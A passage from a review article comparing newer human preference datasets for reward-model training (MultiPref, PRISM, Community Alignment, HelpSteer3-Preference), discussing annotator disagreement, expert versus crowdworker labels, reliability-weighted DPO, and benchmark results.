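The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. In MultiPref, 38% involved length. Formatting, ambiguous requests and different styles of refusal were each a cause in 20%, and a pair could have several causes. Only 14% involved factual errors or other faults in a response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, whereas standard methods treat them as noise.

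The 39% figure alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose that every pair had a truly better response, and that each of four annotators independently found it 88% of the time. They would still fail to agree on

$$1 - 0.88^4 - 0.12^4 \approx 40\%$$

of pairs. The case for taste therefore rests on the sorting by cause, which used small samples. The researchers developed their categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked their agreement with one another on 50 more. They were also inferring other people's motives. Many pairs differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length is not proof that it caused a disagreement. The conclusion is still plausible, because it is hard to see how either necklace response could be the wrong one to prefer.

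### Can a reward model learn that people disagree?

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model should give the two similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained standard reward models on MultiPref and found that they favored one response in these divisive pairs about as strongly as in pairs where people agreed. Given one divisive pair and one that was not, picking the pair with the smaller score gap identified the divisive one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all four labels separately did not help.

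They then trained a model that gives each response a distribution of rewards with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two rewards is distributed as

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ allows for people who judge both responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, and one above 1.5 means a strong preference for A. Suppose that the average difference is 0.5. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of people strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 31% and 16%. A standard reward model would give both pairs the same score difference.

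The new model identified the divisive pair 62% of the time and predicted choices about as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying divisive pairs, but would still miss many of them.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. One judge picked a winner in 73.8% of divisive pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. When one response complied with a request, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. The prompts for these pairs came from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, so MultiPref is not fully independent of the older data.

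### Do experts and crowdworkers choose differently?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's expert annotators with its crowdworkers. The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so there is often no agreed expert label to compare with the crowdworkers'. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. In 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other.

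Across all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a group. The highest figure comes from a rule that gives a split to response A whenever either annotator chose it. Annotators favored response B by 1.78 to 1 overall, so a rule that favors A can easily reverse a result. The 9.2% figure is more trustworthy because it needs no such rule, although Jha notes that it covers only the easier pairs.

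Even the 9.2% doesn't show that expertise changes people's preferences. When two of the four annotators choose A and two choose B, the experts can end up on one side and the crowdworkers on the other by chance. This happens in two of the six ways to assign the votes, so one would expect a third of even splits to look like a reversal if the groups didn't differ. A higher proportion would be evidence that experts have different preferences.

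Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that rankings are robust. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved a model's win rate by about two points, and the best model led by 11, so it was unlikely to lose first place. Two others were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that the switch would change the order of at least one pair 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten models evenly spread over the same range.

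### Does the extra information improve training?

Two methods have produced better results by using MultiPref's extra labels, but neither result shows that collecting them was worth the cost.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and give less weight to labels that are probably wrong. If $p$ is the probability, according to the model in training, that the annotator's choice is the better response, and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

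$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose an annotator picks the short necklace response, and the model gives this choice a 30% chance of being right. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, $w$ is 0.79 and training mostly follows the label. If the reliability is 0.6, $w$ is 0.39 and training leans towards the long response. The method then updates its estimate of the annotator's reliability.

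The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, for ordinary DPO and for DPO with this method:

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| New responses to UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| New responses to UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |

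The UltraFeedback-based data doesn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all its labels as coming from one person. The method helped by a similar amount there as on MultiPref, so the gains on MultiPref may have little to do with knowing who gave each label. With ordinary DPO, Mistral did no better on MultiPref than on the UltraFeedback-based data, and Llama did worse. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels, because the UltraFeedback-based responses were on-policy and MultiPref's were not.

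RE-PO also assumes that each pair has one correct answer. If an annotator consistently prefers short responses and most others don't, the method may treat that preference as unreliability and gradually ignore it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues would want a model to learn from such a disagreement.

Kaufmann and colleagues instead use agreement among annotators to estimate how strongly people prefer one response. If all four annotators choose A over B but only three of four choose C over D, their method trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores of A and B than between those of C and D. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by an average of 3.0 points over 30 runs. It also matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs.

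Other signs of preference strength were less useful. Annotators' statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators spent much of that time writing reasons and answering the other questions.

Saving 30% of the pairs does not obviously justify labelling every pair four times. A team that could afford 42,000 labels could instead label about 42,000 different pairs once, which would give a reward model four times as many examples. The model might also learn from similar pairs how often people disagree. Neither experiment tested this alternative. Repeated labels are much easier to justify for a test set, where researchers need to know which pairs have a clear answer.

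### Three other ways to widen the base

The other three datasets are larger than MultiPref, and each addresses a different weakness in the older data:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Languages | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | About 200 | English | Four |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Almost all English | One |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% not English | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts |
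| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Over 6,400 | English and 13 others | Three, after filtering |

The datasets' sizes are not directly comparable because one comparison in PRISM or Community Alignment can be a choice among four responses, which could supply three preference pairs.

### Who the annotators are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited participants born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples that roughly matched census data. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values, then talked to chatbots and rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 100, without seeing the numbers. About 60% of the 8,011 conversations concerned personal values or controversial subjects. Because the ratings are linked to the surveys, researchers can ask whose preferences a model has learned, which is impossible with HH-RLHF.

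In the main experiment, the researchers simulated different groups choosing a model for everyone. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that did well on average but left non-white participants worse off. Participants usually compared four models at a time, and even the most popular model won only 45% of the time, so no group of annotators could have chosen a single model that most people preferred.

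*PRISM-X*, a follow-up by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested what models learn from this data. In 2025, 530 of the original participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A second had been trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third had also learned each participant's own preferences. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions.

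On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points above ordinary Llama, and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Pooled data therefore provided about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain. The model that received only a description scored 3.6 points below ordinary Llama, partly because its answers were shorter.

These results do not show that a varied group of annotators made the difference, because none of the four models had the same extra training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The two trained models also wrote longer and more flattering responses, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. To prevent a bias towards length, PRISM asked the original models to use no more than 50 words, which also makes its responses unlike most chatbot answers.

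PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only one person rated each conversation, so it is hard to tell whether two people chose differently because of their tastes or because their conversations differed.

### What they can choose between

Recruiting varied annotators is of little use if the responses they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem and introduced Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They first surveyed 15,000 people in these countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' answers in English mostly reflected secular values and individual freedom, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

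Community Alignment uses responses deliberately written to represent diverse values. When a model wrote four independent answers to an everyday question, at least one reflected traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion, only 15% of the time on average. Asking it to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%.

To see whether the variety helped training, the researchers paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the response that better fitted a chosen value, and the researchers trained models on these labels. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers expressed the value better than their untrained versions about 70–90% of the time, compared with only about half the time for models trained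 on either of the other sets.

This is strong evidence that the choice of responses can matter more than the number of models that write them. It also fits Pukdee and colleagues' account of connectivity. But GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment does not test how much models learn from Community Alignment's human labels.

The dataset also has explanations for 44% of its choices. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it better than MultiPref for estimating how a population's preferences divide. Its deliberately varied responses are less suitable for measuring which of two ordinary chatbot answers people prefer. They may also bring values into questions where those values don't belong, as in the examples about sustainability that Movva and colleagues found.

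### Harder tasks and more languages

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired specialists to label tasks that ordinary crowdworkers might judge badly. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages. The programming questions cover 14 languages, including Python and Bash.

The dataset has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, and all 17 models that generated its responses are licensed for commercial use. NVIDIA's researchers also replaced earlier ChatGPT replies in the conversations. PRISM is harder for a company to use because its responses include text from GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose providers have their own terms.

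To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
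| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork's collection | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The paper reports an improvement of about 10 points over existing reward models, but some of that comes from a newer starting model. With the same starting model, the best result on each test is about 5 points above that of the best older dataset, and the two results use different parts of the new data. The whole dataset, which is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference, beats it by only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other. None of the comparisons in the table uses UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF alone.

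The reward model trained on the multilingual part did best on RM-Bench, mainly because it was less influenced by response length. But the model trained on the English parts was more useful for training a chatbot. It raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to only 69.8.

Unlike MultiPref, HelpSteer3-Preference filters out disagreement between annotators. Three to five people judged each pair, but the researchers kept only the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the remaining labels score 0.89, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref. Better training and checking of annotators expl ​ains some of the gap, but the filtering would have raised the score anyway. Filtering gives a reward model clearer examples but makes the dataset much less useful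 for studying why people disagree. The researchers also removed potentially unsafe requests, so the dataset cannot replace the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

### In place of the old datasets, or beside them?

Researchers who study disagreement often use MultiPref in place of the older datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues used it for all their language-model training, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined it with HelpSteer2. Papers on more general training methods are more likely to add it to an experiment on UltraFeedback. Cao and colleagues based their main results on UltraFeedback's prompts and used MultiPref for a further test. *PLC-DPO* trains on the Zephyr version of UltraFeedback and uses all of MultiPref's pairs, but only for evaluation. HelpSteer3 has become a more direct alternative for training reward models, as *RightDiff* shows. These examples are too few to estimate how common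 each practice is.

MultiPref is unlikely to replace UltraFeedback as a general training set because it has a twelfth as many prompts and its responses come from only six models. Its advantage is that it keeps each annotator's labels, which few preference datasets do. Jha looked for other datasets that would allow the same comparison between groups of annotators and found only one, with 292 usable items.

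Because of that scarcity, research on disagreement is already concentrating on the same few datasets. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* each test on four datasets, including MultiPref. Both also use data in which several reward models stand in for people with different tastes, so older preference data may still shape the results through those models.

If everyone switched to MultiPref, they would also inherit its peculiarities, such as the unexplained preference for response B. Other new datasets share material with the old ones. The programming and multilingual prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference come from ShareGPT, which also supplied nearly a third of UltraFeedback's.

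A better default dataset would still help, because researchers would avoid the reversed choices in HH-RLHF and the scoring errors in UltraFeedback. But replacing one dataset with another does not make a result more general, because MultiPref, used alone, could mislead researchers as UltraFeedback can.
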